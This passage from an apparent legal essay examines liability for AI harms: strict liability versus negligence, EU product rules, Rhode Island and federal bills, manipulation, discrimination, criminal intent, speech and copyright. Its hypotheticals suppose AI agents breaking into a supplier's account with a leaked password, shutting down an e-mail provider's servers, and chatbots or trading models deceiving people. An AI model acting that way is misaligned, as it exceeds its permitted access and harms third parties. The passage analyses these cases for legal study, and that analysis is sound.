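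| Earnings | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm to victims | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Deployer's result under negligence law | $200,000 loss | $100,000 gain |
| Deployer's result under strict liability | $200,000 loss | $100,000 loss |

The safeguard is worth buying because it costs $200,000 and prevents $300,000 of harm. Negligence law gives the deployer a good reason to buy it, because without it all ten victims could win, since each could show a 60% chance that it would have prevented their loss. But a deployer that buys the safeguard has been careful, so it owes nothing for the remaining four harms. It makes $100,000 while the victims lose $200,000, so the deployment goes ahead even though it costs more than it is worth.

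Under strict liability the deployer pays for those four harms as well, which turns its $100,000 gain into a $100,000 loss, so it would do better not to deploy the agent. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence law controls how carefully people do something, but not how much of it they do.

The result depends on victims suing. If only half of them do, the safeguard saves the deployer $150,000 in damages under strict liability, which is less than the safeguard costs. The deployer would skip it and make $50,000. Under negligence law, the deployer would still buy the safeguard, because being careful removes its liability and leaves it with $100,000. Strict liability could therefore lead to less care than negligence law for harms that victims rarely notice or can't afford to sue over.

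### Risks too large to pay for

Gabriel Weil, now a law professor at the University of Houston, is the best-known advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and deploying such systems as abnormally dangerous. In a negligence case, a claimant has to identify a precaution the company should have taken. Judges and jurors can assess whether the company should have added a filter, but they are poorly placed to decide whether it should have spent another year on safety research. Under strict liability, the company has to make that judgement itself, because it pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent.

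Strict liability also gives developers less reason to stay ignorant of what their systems might do. A developer that runs 10,000 simulated purchases can fix the problems it finds, and the test report won't expose it to ordinary damages that it wouldn't owe anyway. The report could still support a claim of recklessness.

Ordinary damages don't deter a company from risks so large that it could never pay for them. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same kind of danger. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 million. If its developer could pay only $10 billion, the developer's expected liability is $10,000, so the developer ignores $990,000 of the risk. Suppose the same flaw also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a minor accident. A court could make the developer take account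 of the whole risk by adding $99 million to the damages for that accident (0.01 × $99 million = $990,000).

American courts would have to change their rules to do this. They normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, and Weil would drop that requirement here. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and that jurors may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. If the minor accident caused $1 million of loss, Weil's award would be $99 million, or 99 times the compensation, mostly for a catastrophe that never happened. The award also depends on probabilities that nobody has data to estimate, because the disaster has no precedent. If the true chance were one in ten million, the right award would be about $9.9 million.

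The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a narrower bill for states to copy. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and a developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that its model had acted unexpectedly (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Start-ups, deployers and users would be exempt, which avoids burdening small companies. But the bill would apply strict liability only in the cases where the developer is least likely to be able to pay. Weil's punitive damages would apply earlier, while the developer still has money.

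### Europe's new product rules

American courts are only beginning to treat AI systems as products, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) already defines software as a product, and its preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems. The directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985.

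A claimant doesn't have to prove fault, but must still prove a defect, a loss and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. While the product is within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer is also responsible for defects caused by its updates or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

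Several provisions help claimants who can't inspect how a system works. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

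The presumption for complex products matters most for AI. If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The preamble adds that a claimant in an AI case needn't explain which of the system's characteristics make proof hard. The family of the heart patient whom the hospital's agent moved down the list could use this presumption against the company that made the agent, but they would still need evidence that a defect was likely, such as similar mistakes with other patients.

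The company could then try the defence for undiscoverable defects, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge, up to the time the product left the company's control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so the company's own ignorance isn't enough, even if its AI is unpredictable. Germany's highest civil court interpreted the older version of this defence narrowly in 1995, after a bottle of mineral water exploded. The defence failed because the industry knew that some bottles had hairline cracks, even though the manufacturer couldn't detect every one. On that reasoning, a developer that knows its system gets two answers in a hundred wrong can't rely on the defence just because it didn't know which answers would be wrong. The defence would be more promising for a wholly new kind of behaviour. Member states may also withhold it in some circumstances, and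 Finland and Luxembourg didn't allow it under the old rules.

The timber supplier would get nothing under the directive, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for what they use professionally, but not for purely financial loss. The preamble also excludes information as such, so a chatbot's false accusation would probably fall outside it.

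In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people with other kinds of loss. It would have kept national rules on fault but made fault-based claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Some governments and industry groups had doubted that Europe needed the directive alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. Without it, someone refused a loan by a biased system has to rely on whatever help national law and other EU rules provide.

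### Rhode Island's presumption about the AI's mental state

A bill in Rhode Island dealt directly with the problem of separating wrongful losses from lawful ones. Senator Victoria Gu introduced S 358 in February 2025, and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the House version, H 5224. The text of H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have made developers strictly liable to people who weren't using the model, on two conditions:

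- The model caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it.
- Neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

The bill covered only very large models, mainly those whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million, and copies based on them. It excluded defamation, so it wouldn't have helped someone like Walters.

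For torts that depend on a mental state, jurors would have considered what mental state a person would have had if they had done what the AI did in similar circumstances. A person who finds a supplier's password on a leaked list and logs in with it almost certainly means to enter the account. The law would then have presumed that the AI purchasing agent had the same intent. The developer could have tried to persuade the jurors otherwise, but not by arguing that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

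This resembles the attribution that Gervais and Nay defend, but it avoids the risk of treating an innocent buyer as a hacker. The presumed intent only identifies the agent's conduct as wrongful. The developer is then liable because it trained the model, and courts don't have to pretend that its staff intended a break-in.

The second condition depends on foreseeability but reverses the usual defense, because a developer could avoid strict liability by arguing that the break-in was predictable to somebody else. Suppose the software company built its purchasing agent on another company's model. If the software company could reasonably have anticipated the login, the supplier would have to sue it for negligence instead. If nobody could have anticipated the login, the model's developer would pay, so the bill would have protected victims in the cases that negligence law handles worst. The supplier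 might still have lost, because the bill required an injury that met the "actual harm" requirement of a negligence claim, which may exclude lost profits.

The developer also had two defences. It could show that its model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or that the harm came from a "capabilities failure", the bill's term for a model performing worse than its user expected without doing anything that would be wrongful in a human. For example, a diagnostic tool might miss a cancer that no competent doctor would have found. These defences made the bill less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests. But they depended on the model's conduct, so the developer couldn't escape liability merely by proving that its own engineers had been careful.

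In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), the sponsors of S 358 argued that when a user is innocent, victims have little chance of recovering damages from the user and will struggle to prove that a developer was negligent. Weil supported the bill. A Senate committee held it for further study on 18 March 2025, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June.

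Carson tried again in February 2026 with H 8052. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) kept the presumption about mental states but removed the size threshold and allowed users to claim as well. Anyone who trains an AI system or adjusts an existing model with new data would count as a developer, which could include a three-person start-up. But the bill would also protect developers more than current law does, because meeting the human standard of care would become an "absolute defense", even against claims under the common law or existing statutes. The maker of a self-driving system that drove as well as a careful person could then escape a product liability claim even if it had left out a $5 part that would have prevented the crash. The defences also refer to a "covered model", which the new bill no longer defines. A House committee held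 H 8052 for further study on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

### The CLAIM Act

Liability has become popular in Washington, partly as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). But existing law often requires fault or intent. Weil warned that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being held responsible, according to The Next Web's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026).

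The Next Web reports that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act would change the law on this point by holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill goes further than the AI Agent Accountability Act, under which a developer could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions against hacking. In the example of the million tasks, Trahan's bill would make the developer pay for the four harms that remain after the safeguard, if the agent was responsible for them.

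Trahan published the proposal as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Members of Congress use such drafts to collect comments before introducing a bill, so the wording could change considerably. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Democrats' victory in November gives the idea a better chance of a hearing.

### Innovation and insurance

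Opponents argue that companies will abandon useful products if they have to pay for harm they couldn't prevent. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that two of Hawley's bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. The warning would apply even more strongly to a law that held companies liable even when they had taken reasonable care.

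The million-task example shows when this objection is right. The example includes no benefit from the deployment beyond the deployer's earnings. If customers also gain $150,000 beyond what they pay, the deployment is worth $50,000 overall, but the deployer still loses money under strict liability. The deployer could avoid the loss by raising its prices, but only if customers would pay them.

In the 1980s, for example, lawsuits drove most manufacturers of whooping-cough vaccine out of the American market, although vaccines protect many people who never buy them. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. An AI model that speeds up medical research may also benefit many people who don't pay for it. An AI purchasing agent mostly benefits the firm that uses it, so it is more reasonable to expect its price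 to cover the harm it does.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite policy, which would give companies immunity in return for safeguards such as outside audits and public disclosures. Companies would be more willing to report their failures because they would have less fear of liability, but victims would need another source of compensation.

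Companies also need insurers willing to cover them. Bathaee's doubts about insuring opaque systems have some support in the market. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer may refuse to cover a new system at any affordable price, particularly if one flaw could cause thousands of claims at once. Weil would make insurance compulsory for dangerous systems, so a developer that couldn't find an insurer couldn't deploy its system. That is sensible if insurers refuse because the system is dangerous, but it could keep a safe product off the market if they refuse only because they lack data.

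Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, as amended, reactor operators must buy private insurance, and the whole industry contributes after a large accident. The law caps their combined liability at roughly $16 billion. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give them a reason to monitor one another's safety. The cap makes the risk insurable, but it leaves victims of a worse accident dependent on Congress and weakens the incentive to prevent one. Weil wants punitive damages to make up for that weaker incentive.

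### Open weights and misuse

Strict liability is hardest to apply when several parties shape a system. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model in a cloud company's data centre. The model's developer, the cloud company and the business could each have to pay if the agent harms another firm. A developer that gives its weights away has no sales revenue to cover the damages and no control over the copies. If it had to pay for all the harm the copies caused, it would probably stop publishing weights, and researchers and small companies would lose models they now use freely.

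One response is to hold liable whoever changed the model or put it to commercial use. Under another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a developer would stop being the legal manufacturer once a third party had altered its model both substantially and unforeseeably. But people often remove the safeguards from open models, so a court could easily find that change foreseeable and keep the developer liable. The EU's directive is more favorable to open development. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the resulting defects. The exemption might not protect a large company that publishes weights as part of its business.

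The deployer or user is often easier to find than the developer, but may understand the system much less. Pearson (2026) proposes a "negligence shield" for end users, arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable for existing ways of assigning liability. The shield would suit the furniture maker's buyer, whose one-line request was reasonable, but would be less suitable for the furniture maker itself, which earns money from the agent and can limit its access.

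Deliberate misuse is different because someone acts with intent. Older strict liability rules often don't hold the defendant liable for harm that such a person causes. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody maliciously blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, and the water damaged goods on the floor below. The Privy Council held that the building's occupier was not strictly liable for a stranger's act. Similarly, under Rhode Island's 2025 bill, the developer would not have been strictly liable if the user had intended the model's conduct.

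If developers had to pay for every fraud committed with their models, they would have reason to restrict many harmless requests too, since a fraudster's e-mail can look much like an honest one. Victims may object that a fraudster is usually harder to find and poorer than a developer. A negligence claim against the developer fits misuse better than strict liability, because it lets a court examine whether the developer skipped a worthwhile safeguard or ignored reports about a particular user. A difficulty remains when an agent commits a different wrong from the one its user requested. If someone tells an agent to guess a former partner's e-mail password, and the agent shuts down the e-mail provider's servers to do it, the user intended a crime but not that one. Under the Rhode Island bill, the e-mail provider could hold the model's developer strictly liable only if neither the user nor an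 intermediary could reasonably have anticipated the shutdown.

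## Where can intent be dropped, and where must it stay?

Under strict liability, claimants can win compensation without proving intent. Legislators have also removed intent from some rules against particular conduct, such as market manipulation, by writing tests based on the conduct's effects. Intent is harder to remove from other rules, because requiring it can keep punishment fair, give people notice that they are breaking the law, or leave room for lawful speech and trade. Some of these purposes still matter when the defendant is a company and a machine did the act.

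### Trading that misleads a market

The American ban on spoofing, which Coscia broke, requires intent to cancel the order. The CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, confirmed in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough. Congress could have chosen a lower standard, as it did in a neighbouring provision on disorderly trading just before a market closes, which covers "reckless disregard" as well as intent.

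The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 covers any order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and expressly includes orders placed or cancelled by algorithms. A regulator doesn't have to prove the trader's intent. The trader can avoid liability by showing a legitimate reason and compliance with a practice that the national regulator has formally accepted, but regulators have accepted few practices. A person who spreads false information is liable if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. Intent still matters in criminal law, where a separate directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime at least in serious cases, and only when someone commits it intentionally.

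A European regulator could therefore fine Bathaee's imagined trader for the phantom orders his neural network learned to place, even though he asked only for profits. It could fine him for the false stories the network retweeted only by showing that he should have known they were false.

Removing intent is harder than the European wording suggests, because purpose helps to determine whether a signal is false. Suppose a program bids for 500 contracts, other traders see the demand and the price rises. Bad news then arrives and the program withdraws the bid. The signal was accurate if the program would have bought the contracts a moment earlier, but false if it would always have withdrawn the bid before the order could be filled. One order rarely shows which is true, but a pattern can. If large orders keep appearing on the opposite side of the market from small ones, and disappear whenever the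 small ones go through, the large orders don't represent real demand, whether a person designed the pattern or a model learned it.

*Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (Fletcher, 2021) proposes that the United States similarly drop the mental-state requirement and concentrate on the harm an algorithm causes. Fletcher argues that the present rules encourage wrongdoers to hide behind algorithms, and she links manipulation to "mini-flash crashes", in which prices collapse and recover very quickly. Unlike many scholars, she doubts that more transparent algorithms would be enough. Her case for dropping the requirement is stronger for learning systems than for fixed ones, since a court could infer Coscia's purpose from his software's rules. But a test of harm alone would also catch an honest seller whose large order happened to start a crash, so it would need a defence for ordinary trading.

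The British courts applied an effects-based rule before the 2014 regulation. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the financial regulator could penalise Winterflood, a firm that traded in small companies' shares, without proving that the firm had meant to mislead the market. The regulator had fined Winterflood £4 million, mainly for ignoring warning signs about trades that helped others push up a share price. Such a case would be hard to bring under the American ban on spoofing.

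European enforcement isn't necessarily tougher than American enforcement. The British regulator fined Coscia about $900,000 in 2013 for using his strategy on a London exchange, while in the United States he went to prison. JPMorgan paid American authorities $920 million over spoofing in 2020, even though American law requires proof of intent. In each case people had chosen the trades or designed the strategy, so these cases don't show how either system would handle a pattern that nobody planned.

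In this area, the intent requirement mainly protects lawful trade. High-frequency traders cancel most of their orders, and if every cancellation could bring a fine, they would offer fewer prices to everyone else. The same concern applies equally to a company that trades using a learned model. A rule based on trading patterns, with ordinary business reasons as a defense, can protect honest trading without proof of what anyone was thinking, at least when the penalty is a fine.

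### Job applicants and unintended bias

American employment law requires intent for some discrimination claims but not others. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as refusing to hire women, while disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress amended Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, to cover it in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

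Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because it hadn't shown that the requirements measured anyone's ability to do the work. White employees hired before the requirements existed were performing well without diplomas.

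An effects-based test makes only some disparities illegal. The claimant must show a significant disparity and link it to a particular practice. The employer can then justify the practice as necessary for the job, and the claimant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked. Suppose a screening program advances 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women for a warehouse job because it favours people who played football at school. A claimant could challenge the program without proving that a programmer meant to disadvantage women, and the employer would have to justify favouring football players as necessary for the job.

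The leading AI case concerns Workday, whose software screens applicants for other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. He argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but federal courts in California require more than that knowledge. Tort law usually defines intent less strictly, and knowing that a result is practically certain can be enough. Lin said Mobley could try to revive the claims if he found evidence of intent. She let his disparate-impact claims continue because so many rejections from different employers made it plausible that something in their shared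 software was responsible.

Workday replied that it sold software and wasn't an employer. Lin answered that the discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, and that Workday's customers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone from historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about the design would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés. But a spreadsheet maker would not become an agent just because an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out older applicants. Under this reasoning the agent is Workday, a company, so the court doesn't have to find that the software has a mind.

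Workday denies the claims and says its technology considers only qualifications, not traits such as race or age, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That is a good answer to an accusation of intent but a weaker one to a claim about effects, because other information can stand in for a trait. In June 2026, Lin allowed a claim to proceed that the software used gaps in employment as a sign of disability or illness.

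Most of the case continues. Lin approved a preliminary nationwide group action for the age claims in 2025. In March 2026 she held that job applicants, as well as employees, can sue over unintended age discrimination, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have decided the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. The court had not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

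Under an effects-based test, claimants also need evidence of effects, which the company often controls. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records a June 2026 ruling that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because of attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. This privilege may encourage companies to test for bias, but they may also arrange the tests through their lawyers mainly to keep the results secret.

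### The federal retreat

Since April 2025 the federal government has tried to end disparate-impact liability. President Trump's executive order of 23 April told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and instructed the attorney general to repeal or amend regulations that apply it to programmes receiving federal money, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Justice Department changed those regulations that December. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had supported Mobley earlier in the case, deleted the AI guidance it had cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

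The consumer finance regulator changed lending rules too, declaring in April 2026 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. The new rule took effect on 21 July, although a lawsuit to overturn it is pending, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. If the rule survives, someone who is refused credit by a biased model and sues under the Act may have to prove that the lender meant to discriminate.

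On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, called the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. In its view, the doctrine covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office also proposed requiring employers to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

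This interpretation would turn disparate impact into a way of detecting hidden intent, so it would fail in the AI cases where an effects-based test is most useful. If a model learns from old hiring records to prefer men, and its developers did not want this, there is no hidden intent to detect. The employer could also defend almost any prediction as helpful.

But the president can't repeal Title VII, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't bind judges, so private claimants such as Mobley can still sue. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* reports that the consumer finance regulator itself acknowledged that the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. The retreat matters most to people who can't afford a lawsuit and would have relied on a government agency.

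Supporters of requiring intent make a serious argument that it protects employers' freedom. An employer who fears liability for a disparity may hire by race to improve the numbers, which is itself intentional discrimination. Using AI doesn't remove this danger, since a developer could equalize results by adjusting a model's scores by race or sex, which the 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids for employment tests. But an employer can respond to a disparity by dropping an irrelevant criterion, such as having played football, without treating anyone differently by race or sex. Requiring intent is also meant to avoid unfairly calling someone a bigot, but that matters less when the finding is only that a company's software used a bad criterion.

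### Manipulation by objective or effect

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, combines intent and effect in one prohibition. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, whether distorting behaviour is their objective or their effect. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

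Suppose an investment firm tells its chatbot to maximise sales. The chatbot learns that elderly customers buy more when it falsely warns them that their savings are about to disappear, and some lose their pensions. The firm's objective was ordinary, but the effect could satisfy the rule.

The firm could argue that it didn't act "purposefully", since nobody there chose the technique. But if the word referred only to a designer's purpose, Article 5 would miss many systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) is concerned with such systems, and treats intent as only one of four concepts on which definitions of manipulation depend, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. The AI Act's preamble supports a broader reading of "purposefully", because it says the company need not have intended the significant harm. The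 ban on exploiting vulnerable people doesn't contain the word, so a regulator would have an easier case under that ban.

Foreseeability still matters because, according to the preamble, regulators can't presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion came from factors that were outside the system, beyond the company's control and not reasonably foreseeable. A false rumour on television that makes a customer panic would be such a factor, but a sales technique that the chatbot itself learned would not.

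This rule protects lawful trade through its conditions about distortion and significant harm rather than through a requirement of intent. Advertisers routinely try to influence people, but most don't impair anyone's ability to decide or cause significant harm. These conditions don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the sales pitch.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

American courts are much less willing to drop intent from criminal offences. They presume that Congress meant to require a guilty mind even if a statute doesn't mention one. This presumption is separate from the rule of lenity that helped Perplexity, but both protect people from unexpected criminal liability.

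In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer took three tons of used bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge ruled that this belief was no defence, and the jury convicted him of converting government property. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the offence resembled theft, which had always required a guilty mind.

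In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court applied the presumption to possession of an unregistered machine gun, a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The defendant said his rifle had never fired automatically while he owned it. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun. It distinguished an earlier case about hand grenades because people know grenades are dangerous and likely to be regulated, while millions of Americans lawfully own ordinary guns. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Court also rejected a conviction for online threats that depended only on how a reasonable person would have understood them.

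These cases protect people from unfair blame and from punishment without notice. The furniture maker's buyer can claim both protections, because nothing about asking for the price of oak boards suggests a crime. A company that deliberately tests agents for hacking skills has had much clearer notice of the danger. The argument about personal blame is also weaker for the company, because it can't go to prison and a fine mostly reaches its shareholders. But the argument applies fully to its managers, who can go to prison.

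For some regulatory offences, courts accept less than proof of intent. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), prosecutors did not have to prove that the sellers of opium and coca products knew they were selling narcotics. The justices reasoned that Congress could choose to put the risk on sellers, who could find out what they were selling, rather than on innocent buyers. That reasoning fits AI developers quite well, because they can test their agents and the people whose computers the agents enter can't.

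*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this approach to the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in one of its warehouses, warned him by letter, and found more signs when they returned. He had delegated the problem to staff he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and hadn't done so. A manager has a defense if he shows that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

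Congress could write a similar offence for AI agents, aimed at executives with authority over a product's safeguards. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that an executive of the software company intended the login at the timber supplier. The offence wouldn't cover the buyer, who had no authority over the product. Courts presume that a crime requires a guilty mind, but that presumption is a rule for interpreting statutes, so Congress can usually override it with clear words.

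The penalty would still matter, because conviction without a guilty mind is easier to accept when the punishment is a small fine. But the courts haven't limited such offences to small fines. Balint's offence carried up to five years in prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives after contaminated eggs caused a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew about the contamination. One of the two judges in the majority stressed that the executives had at least been negligent. The same sentence would be much harder to justify for a manager whose agent did something that no reasonable test would have revealed.

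### Speech that a company cannot check

The Constitution limits legislators' power to impose liability for speech without fault, even through a clearly worded statute. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded a city official $500,000 over a civil-rights advertisement with several factual errors. The Supreme Court overturned the award and required public officials to prove actual malice, a rule it later extended to other public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), about a magazine that falsely called a lawyer a communist, the Court held that even private people suing for defamation must prove some fault.

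If a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, *Gertz* rules out strict liability for its false statements, at least on matters of public concern. Judge Cason's refusal to hold OpenAI strictly liable to Walters fits this limit. A state could still let private people sue for negligence, so the duty of care that Ayres and Balkin favour would face a constitutional obstacle mainly when the claimant is a public figure.

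In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must show that the defendant was at least reckless about how others would see his messages. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and a jury convicted him without having to decide whether he understood how threatening they were. If an AI agent sends threats that nobody at its developer knew about or had reason to suspect, prosecutors could not prove recklessness from the words alone.

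Ayres and Balkin are right that a program can't censor itself out of fear. But the defendant in *Sullivan* was also a company, and the justices protected it because errors are inevitable in open debate. To hold it liable, they required a guilty state of mind in the people at the newspaper who were responsible for the advertisement. So a company's involvement doesn't by itself remove the reason for requiring fault.

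A chatbot company's position is closer to that of the bookseller in *Smith v. California* (1959). The Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The justices feared that shops would sell only the books their owners had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books too. A company can't read every answer its chatbot gives, and if it were liable for every falsehood, it might block whole subjects.

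The comparison between a developer and a bookseller has limits, because a bookseller doesn't write the books and can't make all of them more accurate with a single change. A developer can sometimes make its model's outputs more accurate overall by retraining or filtering the model. This difference supports a duty to take reasonable care over the model, but not automatic liability for each sentence it produces.

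### Who made the copy?

In copyright law, whether intent matters depends on who did the copying. A person who copies a protected work without permission infringes directly, even by accident. A different rule applies to a company that only helps someone else infringe, and the Supreme Court greatly reduced the legal risk for such companies in March 2026.

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices that subscribers' connections were being used for piracy. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but ended only 32 subscriptions for infringement during the period in dispute, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

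The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling against Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A claimant can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that particular customers infringe and failing to stop them is not enough.

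Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but would have allowed other ways of proving it. In her example, someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody could be liable for intentionally helping, even without wanting anyone to die. She warned that the majority's rule would let a provider knowingly sell an internet connection to someone whose previous provider had cut them off for years of piracy. Her version of intent is closer than the majority's to the ordinary legal meaning.

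The Supreme Court's ruling will make it harder to sue technology companies whose tools some customers use to infringe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). An AI developer could still be liable if it advertises its model as a way to copy famous cartoons, but merely knowing that some users do this probably would not make it liable, at least for contributing to their infringement.

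Disputes over AI may therefore depend on who made the copy. When a developer copies books to train a model, it acts directly, so its intent doesn't determine whether it infringed, though it can rely on defences such as fair use. It is less clear who makes the copy when a model's output infringes, because American courts often require a deliberate act of copying before they treat a person as the direct infringer. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that customers who pressed "record" on a remote video recorder made the copies, not the cable company that ran it. A court could similarly decide that a chatbot's user makes the copy.

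This could produce an unfair result. Suppose someone asks for a picture of a friendly mouse for a birthday card, and the model produces a close copy of a protected character that the user doesn't recognise. The user who prints and sells the card may infringe without knowing it, while the developer escapes because it intended no infringement. A developer can also be held vicariously liable without knowing about the infringement, but only if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it. In *Cox*, an appeals court had rejected that claim because subscribers, like the customers of many AI companies, paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online.

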